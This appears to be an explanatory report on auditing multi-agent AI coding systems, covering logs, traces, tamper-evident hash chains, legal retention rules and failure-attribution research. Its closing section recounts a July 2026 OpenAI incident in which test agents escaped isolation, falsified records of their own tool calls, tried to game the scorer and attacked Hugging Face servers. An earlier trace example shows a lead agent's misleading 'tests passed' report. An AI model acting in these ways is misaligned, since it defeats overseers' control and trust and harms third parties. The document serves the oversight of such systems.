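09:55:30 issue_id=7f2c issue_identifier=ABC-123 session_id=T1-2 outcome=failed reason=stalled
09:55:41 issue_id=7f2c issue_identifier=ABC-123 session_id=T2-1 outcome=started
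10:30:00 issue_id=7f2c issue_identifier=ABC-123 session_id=T2-1 outcome=completed
```

An auditor can see that two agents, on threads T1 and T2, worked on the ticket, and that the first one stalled during its second turn. Most other questions need another source:

| Question about ABC-123 | Answer in the required log | Where else to look |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Why did the first agent stop? | Only "stalled" | Its transcript, which should end with the hanging test |
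| Which commands did the agents run? | None | The transcripts |
| Did Symphony approve any requests automatically? | None | Symphony's internal events, if the team's version saves them |
| Which instructions did the agents get? | None | The start of each transcript |
| Who moved the ticket to "Todo"? | None | Linear's history |
| What did the code look like when the first agent stalled? | None | Possibly nowhere, because the second agent worked in the same directory |

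A restart erases Symphony's token totals and retry timers. If Symphony had restarted at 9:55:35, the second agent would have started without a retry number, and none of the required fields would have linked it to the stall.

The scripts in the workflow file can fill some of these gaps. One runs after every attempt, including those that time out or that Symphony cancels, and could save a snapshot of the workspace to another machine. Another runs just before Symphony deletes a workspace, but relying on it alone to save a copy is risky, because if it fails or takes longer than 60 seconds, Symphony logs the problem and deletes the workspace anyway.

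A team that builds its own version should also log every automatic approval, every request to Linear, the version of WORKFLOW.md in use and the location of each transcript. These entries are short, so they don't conflict with the advice about large payloads.

### Following work from one agent to another

Fifty transcripts are hard to read together because each covers only one agent's part of the job. A trace connects them. It consists of spans, which are timed records of single operations such as a model call or a test run. Each span has its own ID and the ID of its parent, the operation that caused it. All the spans in a trace share one trace ID.

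To keep a single trace across several programs, each program has to pass the trace ID and the ID of its current span to any program it starts. Programs usually pass these IDs in a line called "traceparent", which the W3C Trace Context standard defines. Anthropic says its software kit for building agents passes this line to Claude Code automatically if the surrounding application already has a span open. A subagent's model calls and tool calls then appear under the tool call that started the subagent. GitHub's *Built-in telemetry support* describes a similar mechanism for applications built on Copilot.

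An imaginary trace of a lead and two subagents, leaving out most of the model calls, might contain these spans:

| Span | Parent | Agent | Operation | Start | Length |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A | None | Lead | Work on the download button | 9:00:31 | 6 min 20 s |
| B | A | Lead | Start the "button" subagent | 9:01:00 | 4 min |
| C | B | Button | Edit the report page | 9:03:10 | 1 s |
| D | A | Lead | Start the "tests" subagent | 9:01:02 | 2 min 30 s |
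| E | D | Tests | Run the tests, which pass | 9:02:40 | 25 s |
| F | A | Lead | Write the final message | 9:06:30 | 15 s |

Tracing span E back through D to A shows that the "tests" subagent ran the tests and that the lead started that subagent. But the tests finished at 9:03:05, five seconds before the other subagent edited the page, and no later span shows another test run. If the lead reports in its final message that all tests passed, the report is true but misleading, because the tests ran on the old page. Neither subagent's transcript alone would make this obvious.

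A trace usually stops at the task board. If the agent on ABC-124 files a new ticket and Symphony starts another agent on that ticket, Linear doesn't automatically pass on the trace ID. The operator could have Symphony's Linear tool write the trace ID on the new ticket, then link the new agent's trace to the old one.

Many engineering teams store only a sample of their traces, which is enough for finding slow parts of a program. An operator who wants to use traces as evidence has to keep all of them, because otherwise a trace may be missing only because it wasn't stored.

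### OpenTelemetry's unfinished vocabulary

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for traces, logs and measurements that works with many vendors' tools. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* proposes common names for what agents do, such as "invoke_agent" for starting an agent's work and "execute_tool" for a tool call. Each span, the record of one operation, can include the agent's ID, name and version, and an ID for the conversation. Spans omit the text of the messages unless the operator asks for it.

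OpenTelemetry's sample agent ID looks like one for a configured role, not a session, so an investigator also needs the conversation's ID.

The conventions are still in "Development" status, and their names can change. OpenTelemetry tells existing software not to switch to newer versions by default, so two tools may use different names for the same thing. According to Wang (2026), writing for the AI infrastructure company TrueFoundry, the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June and had made no official release there by August 21. Operators can use the conventions now, but they should store the conventions' version number with the records so that someone can still interpret them in two years.

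### What Claude Code and Codex export and keep

Claude Code can send out three kinds of data, according to Anthropic, and the operator turns on each one separately:

- Metrics count tokens, costs, sessions, lines of code and decisions about tools.
- Log events record each prompt, model request, request error and tool result.
- Traces, still in beta, contain spans for each interaction, model request, tool call and hook (a script that runs at a set point).

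*Claude Code*, a guide from the monitoring software vendor Last9, lists the fields in each span. The span for a subagent's model request includes the IDs of the subagent and its parent. Another span records how long Claude Code waited for a person to answer a permission prompt. An auditor could use that time to check how carefully people approve requests.

Overseers still need the transcripts as well as the traces. Fiddler, another monitoring company, says the spans don't include model responses or the inputs and outputs of tools. An overseer may therefore see that a subagent ran a command for 40 seconds but have to open the transcript to find out which command it was. freeCodeCamp adds that people can reliably match the exported data to session IDs, but not to the names they give their sessions.

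Codex can export OpenTelemetry events too, including approval decisions and tool results. The operator has to turn this on, and including the text of prompts requires a separate setting. Codex also stores transcripts on the machine where it runs. Symphony can optionally run agents on several machines, which would spread the transcripts across them. The operator should collect them centrally soon after each session, because a machine may no longer have its files when someone needs them.

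Claude Code keeps some team files longer than others. According to Anthropic, it deletes the team's configuration file when the session ends. This file lists each member's name, agent ID and, usually, role. Without it, an investigator may know that "researcher" approved something but have to search the transcripts to find out which agent had that name. The task list and transcripts stay on the computer for 30 days by default, and the operator can change that period. The task list's folder is named after the first eight characters of the lead's session ID, so an investigator can still match the list to the transcripts.

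Claude Code can run a team's own script whenever an agent creates or completes a task, and the script could copy the configuration and the mailboxes to safer storage. The copies won't be complete, because Claude Code removes incorrectly formatted messages when it reads a mailbox file. Some agents also lack the task list tools and coordinate only through messages, so there is no task list to save.

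### Making a record hard to change

Transcripts and team files in the user's home directory are weak evidence of what an agent did if the agent can edit them. An agent that runs with Amelia's permissions and no sandbox can change these files as easily as it changes code.

The harness or a gateway should instead send each entry to a separate service as soon as the action happens. The credential for that service should allow adding entries but not changing or deleting them. The agent shouldn't have the credential, because it could use it to add false entries. It also helps to control where the records are sent. Anthropic notes that on computers a company manages, Claude Code may remove export addresses that a developer has set. This makes it harder to divert the records.

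The service's own administrators could still alter the entries. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and changing a single letter produces a completely different one. In a chain, each entry's fingerprint also covers the previous fingerprint:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *e*ₙ)

Here *H* is the hash function, *e*ₙ is the new entry and ‖ means that the two texts are joined end to end. The two puzzling changes to ticket ABC-125 could produce this chain, with invented fingerprints that are much shorter than real ones:

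| Entry | Previous fingerprint | Record | New fingerprint |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | 0000 | 10:02:00, session T1 changed the description of ABC-125 | 8f3a |
| 2 | 8f3a | 10:04:00, session T4 moved ABC-125 to "Todo" | c27e |
| 3 | c27e | 10:04:25, Symphony started session T9 on ABC-125 | 51d9 |

Suppose someone changes "T4" to "T1" in entry 2 to blame the other agent. The fingerprint of entry 2 becomes, say, 94b0, but entry 3 still contains c27e, so a check fails. A more careful forger could recalculate entries 2 and 3 so that the chain looks valid. The last fingerprint would then differ from 51d9, but this could be detected only if someone outside the forger's control had a copy of 51d9. Detecting the deletion of entry 3 from the end requires the same copy. The operator could send the latest fingerprint to the outside auditor every hour without revealing anything about the agents' work.

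A chain can't show that an entry was true when the service received it, or that every action produced an entry. To check either, an overseer needs a source the service doesn't control, such as Linear's history, the code host's list of uploads or the network's record of connections. If the gateway recorded 41 changes to tickets on Tuesday and Linear shows 43 under the same account, either the gateway missed two or someone used the credential without going through the gateway. In the mass deletion of computing jobs at Anthropic, the only such evidence was the missing jobs themselves.

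Comparing sources also requires clocks that agree. In the trace above, the edit came five seconds after the tests ended. If the subagents had run on two machines whose clocks differed by ten seconds, the tests might actually have covered the new page. Machines can synchronize their clocks over the network to within well under a second, and the operator should set an alert for any that drift.

Finally, the operator has to decide what happens when recording fails. Symphony carries on, which suits a team that cares most about finishing tickets. If agents can change customer data, it's safer to hold off on new sessions until recording works again, though a fault in the logging service would then hold up work across the whole board.

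### An agent team built for auditing

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) tests how much an auditor can reconstruct from complete transcripts. The paper's system, VISION-CC, is a team of Claude Code agents that ran X-ray experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. One scientist set the goals, and a lead agent assigned work to other agents that controlled the instrument, analyzed the data and chose where to measure next. The system saved every message between the scientist and the agents, and every message the agents sent each other, across three experiments totaling more than 50 active hours.

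Afterward, an auditing agent searched the transcripts for ideas, decisions, findings and corrections. It linked them into chains that ran, for example, from someone's idea to the decision to adopt it, the code edit that followed and the result. A link counted only if at least two of three verifiers, all runs of the same Claude model, agreed that it was real.

People and two OpenAI models then checked samples of the chains. A chain passed only if every link was right, including who had taken each step. The models confirmed 79% to 94% of the chains, depending on the group, while people confirmed 62% to 86%.

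These rates are good enough for describing how a team works. The auditing agent estimated that 42% to 52% of decisions drew on another participant's input, or 37% to 46% when counting only chains that both OpenAI models confirmed. But if up to 38% of the chains in a group contain a disputed link, nobody should blame a particular agent because of one chain without reading the messages. The people checked far fewer chains than the models did, including only 34 random ones, so their rates are less certain. All three experiments involved the same scientist and laboratory.

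Even a complete record can miss an error. In one of the transcripts, the scientist wanted measurements as close together as 0.01 millimetres, and the lead checked the setting and confirmed it. But the scientist noticed on a plot that the measurements were still 0.05 millimetres apart, because the code wasn't applying the setting. An auditor who read only the lead's confirmation would have thought the setting was working. Records should therefore include the effect of a change, such as the number of entries an import skips, as well as the setting that was supposed to produce it.

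It also matters that VISION-CC kept every agent's transcript. In the second experiment, Claude Code had to condense the lead's context 21 times, and the other agents corrected many of the lead's statements about their work. Someone with only the lead's transcript could have believed some of those statements.

A coding team could link decisions to edits in the same way, because Claude Code's transcripts store the old and new text of each edit an agent makes with its editing tools. When an agent edits a file with a shell command, the transcript may store only the command, so the team would need Git's history for those edits. The evaluation measured whether the auditing agent read the transcripts correctly. It did not test whether an agent could have altered them first, which depends on the protections described above.

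### Volume, secrets and staff privacy

Storage is the smallest cost. If fifty agents each run ten sessions a day and the average transcript is 5 megabytes, the team collects 2.5 gigabytes a day, or about 900 gigabytes a year. Storing a year's transcripts in ordinary cloud storage costs around $20 a month. Monitoring services that make everything searchable charge far more per gigabyte, so it makes sense to send them only the short log entries and traces and keep the full transcripts in cheap storage.

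Secrets are harder to deal with. When an agent opens a settings file that contains a database password, the password becomes part of the transcript, and everyone who can read the transcript can use it. Software can search for text that looks like a password and remove it, but it will miss some. Keeping production passwords out of the agents' reach also keeps them out of the transcripts.

Removing a secret later can break a hash chain, because the fingerprint no longer matches the text. If the operator stores the text separately and puts only its fingerprint in the chain, they can later delete the text without breaking the chain. The operator should add a random value to a short text, such as a name, before hashing it, because someone could otherwise guess the name by trying likely ones. The operator should delete that value along with the text.

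The same method can help protect personal data about staff. According to Last9, the span for each prompt to Claude Code includes the user's email address. The operator could replace the address with a code before storing the trace.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's detailed logging rules cover only the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the systems operate. The company that provides the system and the organization that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, sets a different period. The Act's ten-year retention period applies to technical documentation, not to these logs. Article 12 doesn't require hash chains or any particular log format.

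These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them until December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Because the dates have moved once, operators should check the current text of the Act.

Writing software isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so a team that runs Symphony on an ordinary import program doesn't normally have to keep logs under these articles. Coding agents don't become high-risk by writing code for a high-risk product, such as a program that ranks job applicants, but the product needs its own logs, and its provider has to document how it was developed.

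The orchestrator could become high-risk if the company used it to manage people. The Act's list includes AI systems meant to evaluate workers' performance or assign them tasks based on their behaviour. An orchestrator that passed the hardest reviews to the engineers its model rated most careful might qualify. An agent that acts as a safety component of an electricity grid, rather than just writing code for the grid's operator, might also qualify.

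Coding agents that the AI Act doesn't cover can still be subject to other rules. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers any transcript that identifies a person, and requires the operator to have a purpose for keeping it and to delete it when that purpose ends. In Germany, the works council has a say over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour, which probably includes systems that record email addresses in their traces. If agents can reach systems that handle payment cards, the card industry's security standard requires the operator to keep audit logs for a year. In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve the relevant records, so it needs a way to suspend automatic deletion.

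Most teams can therefore largely decide for themselves how long to keep transcripts. Claude Code's default of 30 days is short for problems that surface slowly, and even the six months that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems would not have covered the January incident that Anthropic found in August. A reasonable compromise is to keep full transcripts for a year when agents can affect customers' data or production systems, and to delete other transcripts sooner.

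## Tracing an action or a failure to one agent

Action attribution means finding the agent that took an action. Failure attribution means finding the agent whose step caused a task to fail. These can be different agents.

Suppose ticket ABC-140 asks for faster imports. The main agent starts a subagent called "search" to find work that the import program could skip. The import program saves a copy of every row it fails to import, and "search" reports that nothing uses these copies. It has missed a separate program that retries them every night. The main agent passes the report to another subagent, "edit", which runs a command that changes `save_failed_rows` from `true` to `false`. The tests pass and a person approves the change. A month later, Amelia discovers that the rows that failed to import are gone.

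Good records can prove that "edit" ran the damaging command, but "edit" was following an instruction based on another agent's wrong summary. The main agent could have checked that summary, and the reviewer could have asked what the copies were for. Records alone may not be enough to determine which of these mistakes caused the loss.

### From a faulty line to a person

Amelia starts from the line in the code and works backward to find out who changed the setting. Each link in the trace needs an identifier that appears in both of the records it connects.

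| Link | What joins the two | If it is missing |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Line to commit | The commit's hash, which Git stores with its history | Amelia can't tell when the line changed |
| Commit to pull request | The same hash in the code host's record of the pull request | She can't find the review or the approval |
| Pull request to ticket | The identifier ABC-140 in the branch name or description | She has to guess the purpose from dates and wording |
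| Ticket to session | The thread ID, in a log entry that also has the ticket's ID | She can't tell which of several attempts made the change |
| Session to turn | The turn ID | She has to search the whole run, which may have 20 turns |
| Turn to tool call | The tool call's ID, which also appears on its result | She can't show which command changed the line |
| Tool call to main agent | The IDs of the subagent and its parent | The trace stops at "edit", and the source of its instruction stays unknown |
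| Main agent to person | The ticket's history, or a token that names the person | She can't tell who authorized the work |

Git normally shows the latest commit that changed a line. If an agent reformatted the file last week, that commit may be the wrong one, and Amelia has to search the line's earlier history. If the team combined the commits when merging, she also needs the original commits.

The last two rows follow the delegation chain upward, in this case from "edit" to the main agent and then to the product manager who moved ABC-140 to "Todo". The product manager authorized faster imports, but the trace shows that no person authorized the decision to throw away failed rows.

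Git supplies the link from line to commit by itself. The next five links, from the commit to the tool call, depend on records that the operator has to set up. If each survives 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all five survive is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

Amelia could trace about 77% of actions from end to end, even though each record looks reliable on its own. Tracing 95% of them would require each link to be intact about 99% of the time.

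If the orchestrator writes the session's ID into every commit, Amelia can go straight from the commit to the session. That leaves only three links, so the trace succeeds about 86% of the time. She still needs the pull request and the ticket to find out who approved and requested the work. MewDesign's system partly does this, because Pang and colleagues label its records with the work item, the phase of work and the exact version of the code.

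A team can measure how often it can trace code to one agent by picking 50 random lines from last month's merged changes and trying to trace each one. The link that fails most often is the first one to repair.

### What counts as the cause

Most research on failure attribution looks for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Wang, Xie and Huo (2026), in *TrajAudit*, define it formally. If *Z* is 1 when a run fails and 0 when it succeeds, the decisive step is

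the smallest *t* for which *Z*(run with step *t* corrected) = 0

The steps before *t* stay the same, and the agents continue from the corrected step. In the ABC-140 example, this rule picks the report by "search", assuming the other agents would have left the setting alone if they had known about the nightly program.

Under other rules, the blame can fall on a different agent. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) blames a later agent if it was supposed to catch the mistake and didn't. If the main agent's instructions told it to check its subagents' reports, it would be blamed under this rule, because the mistake was still recoverable until that check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) looks for the earliest step where the run went off course in a way that led to the failure, which may come before the decisive step. Anyone comparing two investigations should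 therefore check that they used the same rule.

### Asking a model to read the log

The standard test of automated failure attribution is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reports that 126 of the runs come from automatically generated systems and average 8.7 steps, while 58 come from hand-built systems and average 51.6. The tasks are general, such as looking up facts on the web, rather than programming.

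In the original tests, the best results were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. The benchmark introduced three ways of asking a model, which Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, repeated with a 2026 model, GLM-5.2, and compared with their own method:

| Method | What the model does | Right agent | Exact step |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Whole log at once | Reads everything, then names an agent and a step | 62.5% | 17.9% |
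| Step by step | Reads one more step at a time until it finds the decisive error | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Binary search | Decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this with that half | 54.9% | 31.5% |
| DeFA | Maps which steps used earlier results, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects | 72.3% | 52.7% |

A model that reads the whole log has the full context, which seems to help it name the agent, but it often picks the wrong step. A model that goes step by step can end the search too soon if it mistakes an early step for the error. Binary search needs only about six decisions for a log of 52 steps, but one wrong decision discards the half that contains the error. If each decision is right 90% of the time, all six are right only 53% of the time.

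DeFA improves on these methods by connecting steps that may be far apart. In one run, an agent had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. At step 12, another agent retrieved a list with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. The counting agent left the film out at step 16, and at step 19 the system answered five instead of six. DeFA identified step 16 as the source of the failure, as the human annotators had.

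*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) goes further and checks how an agent used the information it received. It distinguishes agents that introduce an error from those that pass it on or repair it, which is the distinction between "search" and "edit". A suspicious handoff is still weak evidence by itself. On Who&When, only 11.9% of the decisions BLADE flagged as introducing an error were the decisive step.

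### Where the results stand in late 2026

Failures are still hard to trace in long logs. BLADE identifies the exact step at fault in 54.0% of Who&When's short runs but only 31.0% of the long ones. In these tests, the model wasn't given the correct answer to the original task, and operators usually don't have it either.

A stronger model helps more with identifying the agent responsible for a failure than with identifying the exact step. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted Claude Opus 5 directly, and it named the right agent in 82.1% of long runs but the right step in only 35.7%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 28 long runs. If so, a single run changes the result by almost four points.

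Zheng and colleagues also found that small open models contain more information about the failing step than their answers show. A simple classifier that read the internal activity of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model found the exact step in 47.6% of short runs, while the model's own answers were correct in at most 14.3%.

A newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro* (2026), has 12,326 failures, each made by replaying the beginning of a successful run and then inserting one error at a known step. On 300 of its text runs, DeFA found the exact step 80.3% of the time. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) showed that cues other than the error itself can reveal where it was inserted. In one of the benchmark's systems, the agent's recorded reasoning stopped at the inserted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Models trained on those runs scored nearly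 100%, then lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps.

On another benchmark, Xu and Gao tested a classifier that read only one turn at a time. It found 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones, which the agents made themselves. This is a reason for operators to give more weight to results on natural errors.

Tracing a failure also depends on what the log records. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures with logs of everything each agent received and wrote. An investigating model found the exact step that caused the failure in about 30% of these runs, but in only about 17% without the agents' inputs and the details of the system's design. They also estimate that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of the original Who&When failures from the agents' outputs alone. In the ABC-140 example, the output from "edit" shows only the changed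 setting, so Amelia also needs the instruction it received.

Results for coding agents are scarcer. Chen and colleagues' set includes 44 failed runs of SWE-Agent, a single coding agent with separate functions such as planning and tool use. The best method identified the right function in 63.6% of them and the exact step in 34.1%, though the models in these tests date from 2025. Wang and colleagues built RootSE, a benchmark of 102 coding failures. Failures in coding runs are hard to trace because the runs often have 20 to over 100 steps, and most of their text is tool output unrelated to the failure. TrajAudit hides most of this output, uses the failed test as a clue and lets the investigating model reopen hidden parts. It improved on the best earlier method by up to 21.6%.

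Accuracy is a bigger obstacle than cost. BLADE's model calls cost about $1.90 for 1,228 failed runs, so an operator can afford to run a tool like this on every serious failure. The operator should still treat its answer as a suggestion of where to start reading.

### Replaying the run with one step changed

Whether an error was decisive depends on what would have happened without it, which a log doesn't record. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished transcript isn't enough to distinguish the cause of a failure from something that merely happened alongside it. They recommend testing the explanation by running the agent again.

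For ABC-140, the test would work like this:

1. Restore a copy of the workspace as it was just before the main agent read the report from "search". The copy should use a test database so the replay can't delete anything real.
2. Replace the report with a correct one that mentions the nightly program, and change nothing else.
3. Let the main agent continue, and record whether the setting changes.
4. Repeat the test several times with the correct report and several times with the original one.

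If the agents switch the setting off in nine of ten runs with the original report and in none with the corrected one, the original report very probably caused them to do it. If they switch it off about equally often with either report, Amelia should look for another cause.

The unchanged runs are essential because a model can respond differently to the same input. If the task would succeed on 30% of unchanged reruns, one success after correcting a step is weak evidence that the correction helped. Five successes in a row are much stronger evidence, because they would happen only about 0.2% of the time if the correction made no difference.

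Wang and colleagues checked the labels in RootSE by replaying 30 of the failures. In each, they corrected the marked step and let the agent continue, and all 30 runs succeeded. This is good evidence that the marked steps mattered, though they note that it doesn't prove any of them was the only cause. In Chen and colleagues' tests, replaying suspected steps raised accuracy at identifying the exact step only from 30.3% to 33.3%.

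A replay can also differ from the original run without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored five copies of each state and compared them with the original run. The copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position of the random number generator. Once they saved that too, all 24 cases matched the original.

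The differences didn't change the final result in any of these cases, so checking only the final results would have missed them. The tests used a fixed program instead of a language model, and a model on a vendor's computers would add variation that the operator may not be able to control. So operators should check that an unchanged replay behaves like the original run before they rely on a changed one.

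### When several steps share the cause

Sometimes a failure requires every mistake in a chain. In the import example, the rows would have survived if "search" had found the nightly program, the main agent had checked the report, or the reviewer had rejected the change. The usual definition blames "search" only because its mistake came first. This rule breaks the tie but doesn't show which agent was most at fault.

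In other cases, any one of several mistakes would have caused the failure by itself. Suppose an agent on ABC-141 had also deleted the nightly program, believing it was obsolete. The rows would be lost even if "search" had written a perfect report, and they would also be lost if the agent on ABC-141 had done nothing. Correcting either mistake alone wouldn't save the run, so neither meets the definition of a decisive error.

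To find such causes, an investigator has to correct several steps together, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of suspect steps. *CatchBench* (2026) describes 148 agent runs in which people marked 841 errors, almost six per run. Six suspect steps give 2⁶ − 1 = 63 combinations, and each needs several replays.

Benchmarks tend to leave out these difficult cases. Wang and colleagues kept only runs with exactly one failing test, because several failing tests might have had different causes. This reduced their set from 364 runs to 102.

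Experts also disagree about which steps were mistakes. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) had three experts mark every step they thought contributed to the failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, and only one marked 56.1%. The study deliberately gave the experts no shared view of how the agents should have approached the task, which caused some of the disagreement. The two annotators of RootSE had a common guideline and agreed much more often. Before investigating which agent failed, an operator who wants consistent findings should therefore write down what each agent was supposed to check.

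Even a sensible rule can point to the wrong step. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) warns that capable agents increasingly repair their own early mistakes, so an investigator who blames the first error in the log may be blaming one the agent had already fixed. An investigator can also blame a step that came too late. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), later steps can look worse than the one that caused the failure because they inherit its error.

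### Failures between agents and in the design

Some failures don't belong to any single agent. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted failures into 14 types, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that the collection covers more than 1,600 runs. The types form three groups, with these approximate shares in an early version of the study:

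| Group | Share of failures | How it could look in ABC-140 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Specification and system design | 42% | Nobody told the agents that failed rows must survive |
| Coordination between agents | 37% | "Search" didn't mention which folders it had left out |
| Checking and finishing the work | 21% | No test covered the nightly program |

Almost four in five failures therefore arose in the system's design or between agents. Wang and colleagues cite the 37% figure as one reason they left multi-agent runs out of RootSE, so its results don't cover the handoffs that an orchestrator adds.

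The percentages describe what the labelers found in finished logs, which isn't always what caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that failures in checking also appeared often in successful runs. Changing the design gives stronger evidence that it matters, and two such changes in the study by Cemri and colleagues improved results by 9.4% and 15.6%.

Coding agents can also inherit problems through the code itself, so an agent may fail because of an earlier agent's mistake even if its own work is correct. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a benchmark called ChainSWE, in which agents fix a series of bugs in the same project. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each started from a correct copy of the code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on earlier agents' work.

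The task can also be at fault. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested a system that decides whether a software task failed because of the agent's mistake or because of a defect in the task, such as a bad test. The best version agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other. Weaker models too often attributed the agent's mistakes to the task, so a team should check some of these verdicts by hand before rewriting its tickets.

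### When the log can't decide

An investigator should report what the records prove separately from what they only suggest. For ABC-140, the finding could read: "The 'edit' subagent changed the setting on the main agent's instruction. The 'search' subagent's report was wrong and probably contributed. We haven't tested whether the main agent would have kept the setting if the report had been correct." *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) suggests naming a primary cause and contributing causes, or leaving a case marked as contested when the source systems disagree.

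If the failure is serious, it's worth asking several models to investigate. In and colleagues found that combining models from different companies matched the experts' rankings better than asking one model three times. The models should work separately, and a person should then read the steps that most of them name. A replay requires a saved copy of the workspace, and it's worth the extra work when the answer would change what the team does next.

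The team can make repairs before deciding which agent was at fault. If several mistakes were each necessary for the loss, preventing any one would have saved the rows. Amelia could add a test that a failed row is retried, require search reports to list the folders they covered, and have a person approve any change that stops the program from saving data. MewDesign's agents avoid part of the problem because they don't pass summaries directly to each other. Each one reads the ticket, the approved plan and the current code, which takes longer but gives it a chance to notice another agent's mistake.

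Blaming one session also achieves little by itself, because that session has ended and the next one will probably use the same model and instructions. If Amelia is responsible for a whole group of changes, as Romanchuk and Bondar propose, she has to answer for the lost rows whichever subagent was at fault. She should also record what evidence was missing, such as the list of files that "search" opened, and have the harness save it from then on.

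## The July 2026 OpenAI incident: working out what 1,200 agents did

To find out why the rows in ABC-140 disappeared, Amelia follows one change through records her team set up in advance. In the summer of 2026, investigators had to work out what roughly 1,200 agents had done together at OpenAI. Nobody had planned for those agents to work together.

### What happened

On July 7, OpenAI resumed a set of security tests that ran tens of thousands of agents at once. Each agent had a task from ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can break into a program through a particular flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them.

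Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed were among those 198. Agents that got stuck found they could leave notes for one another on a shared internal service, which became a message board. The agents got around their isolation and altered some records of their own actions. Between July 11 and 13, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

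*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account of how the agents behaved. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

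Most of the agents were trying to find out how the test would score them. They already had a way to produce the expected answers, but believed a scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version of the test had no such scorer.

### Six days, 1,300 transcripts and $400,000

The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days, over three visits between July 30 and August 16. They ended up with two main sets of data:

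- about 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most were fragments of some 6,000 files that agents had split up to share, and about 63,000 were ordinary messages;
- about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long.

They also talked to nine OpenAI researchers. Nobody could read this much text in six days, so models did most of the reading, which cost about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. BLADE, which answered only one fixed question about each failure, cost a fraction of a cent per run.

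The first transcripts gave a very incomplete picture. OpenAI had picked this set of about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues took 15 board messages about the attack and searched the set for the agents that wrote them, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and found the agents that wrote 25% of them.

For the third visit, OpenAI followed a simpler rule and supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board during the week in question. The investigators learned only then that some agents had falsified records of their tool calls. A search for known signs of an attack mostly finds agents that did what the investigator already suspects. Selecting every agent that used the same service means more reading, but it can reveal behavior that nobody thought to search for.

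### Tying messages to agents and times

Agents on the board chose their own names, such as PHASEONE10841, and any agent could post under any name. To find out which agent had written a message, the investigators needed the tool call that posted it.

They had a model go through the transcripts in stretches short enough to fit in its context. For each stretch, the model listed the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important it read. Matching the two lists connected the author of a message to the agents that acted on it.

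Messages were easy to misread without this connection. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of some joint project. On their third visit, they discovered it was an agent's name.

The transcripts also lacked times for single actions, and gave only an approximate start and end for each run. But agents sometimes saw a clock, for instance when a command printed the date. If an agent saw time *t*₁ at entry *k*₁ and time *t*₂ at entry *k*₂, the estimate for an entry *k* in between is

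*t* ≈ *t*₁ + (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × (*k* − *k*₁)/(*k*₂ − *k*₁)

For example, if an agent saw 14:00 at entry 100 and 14:20 at entry 140, entry 110 probably happened at about 14:05. The formula assumes that every entry took the same amount of time, so one slow command can make the estimate wrong.

Wijk and colleagues tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from their neighbors. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, though, so the test mostly covered places where the method works well. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for the actions that fell between known times were within a few minutes.

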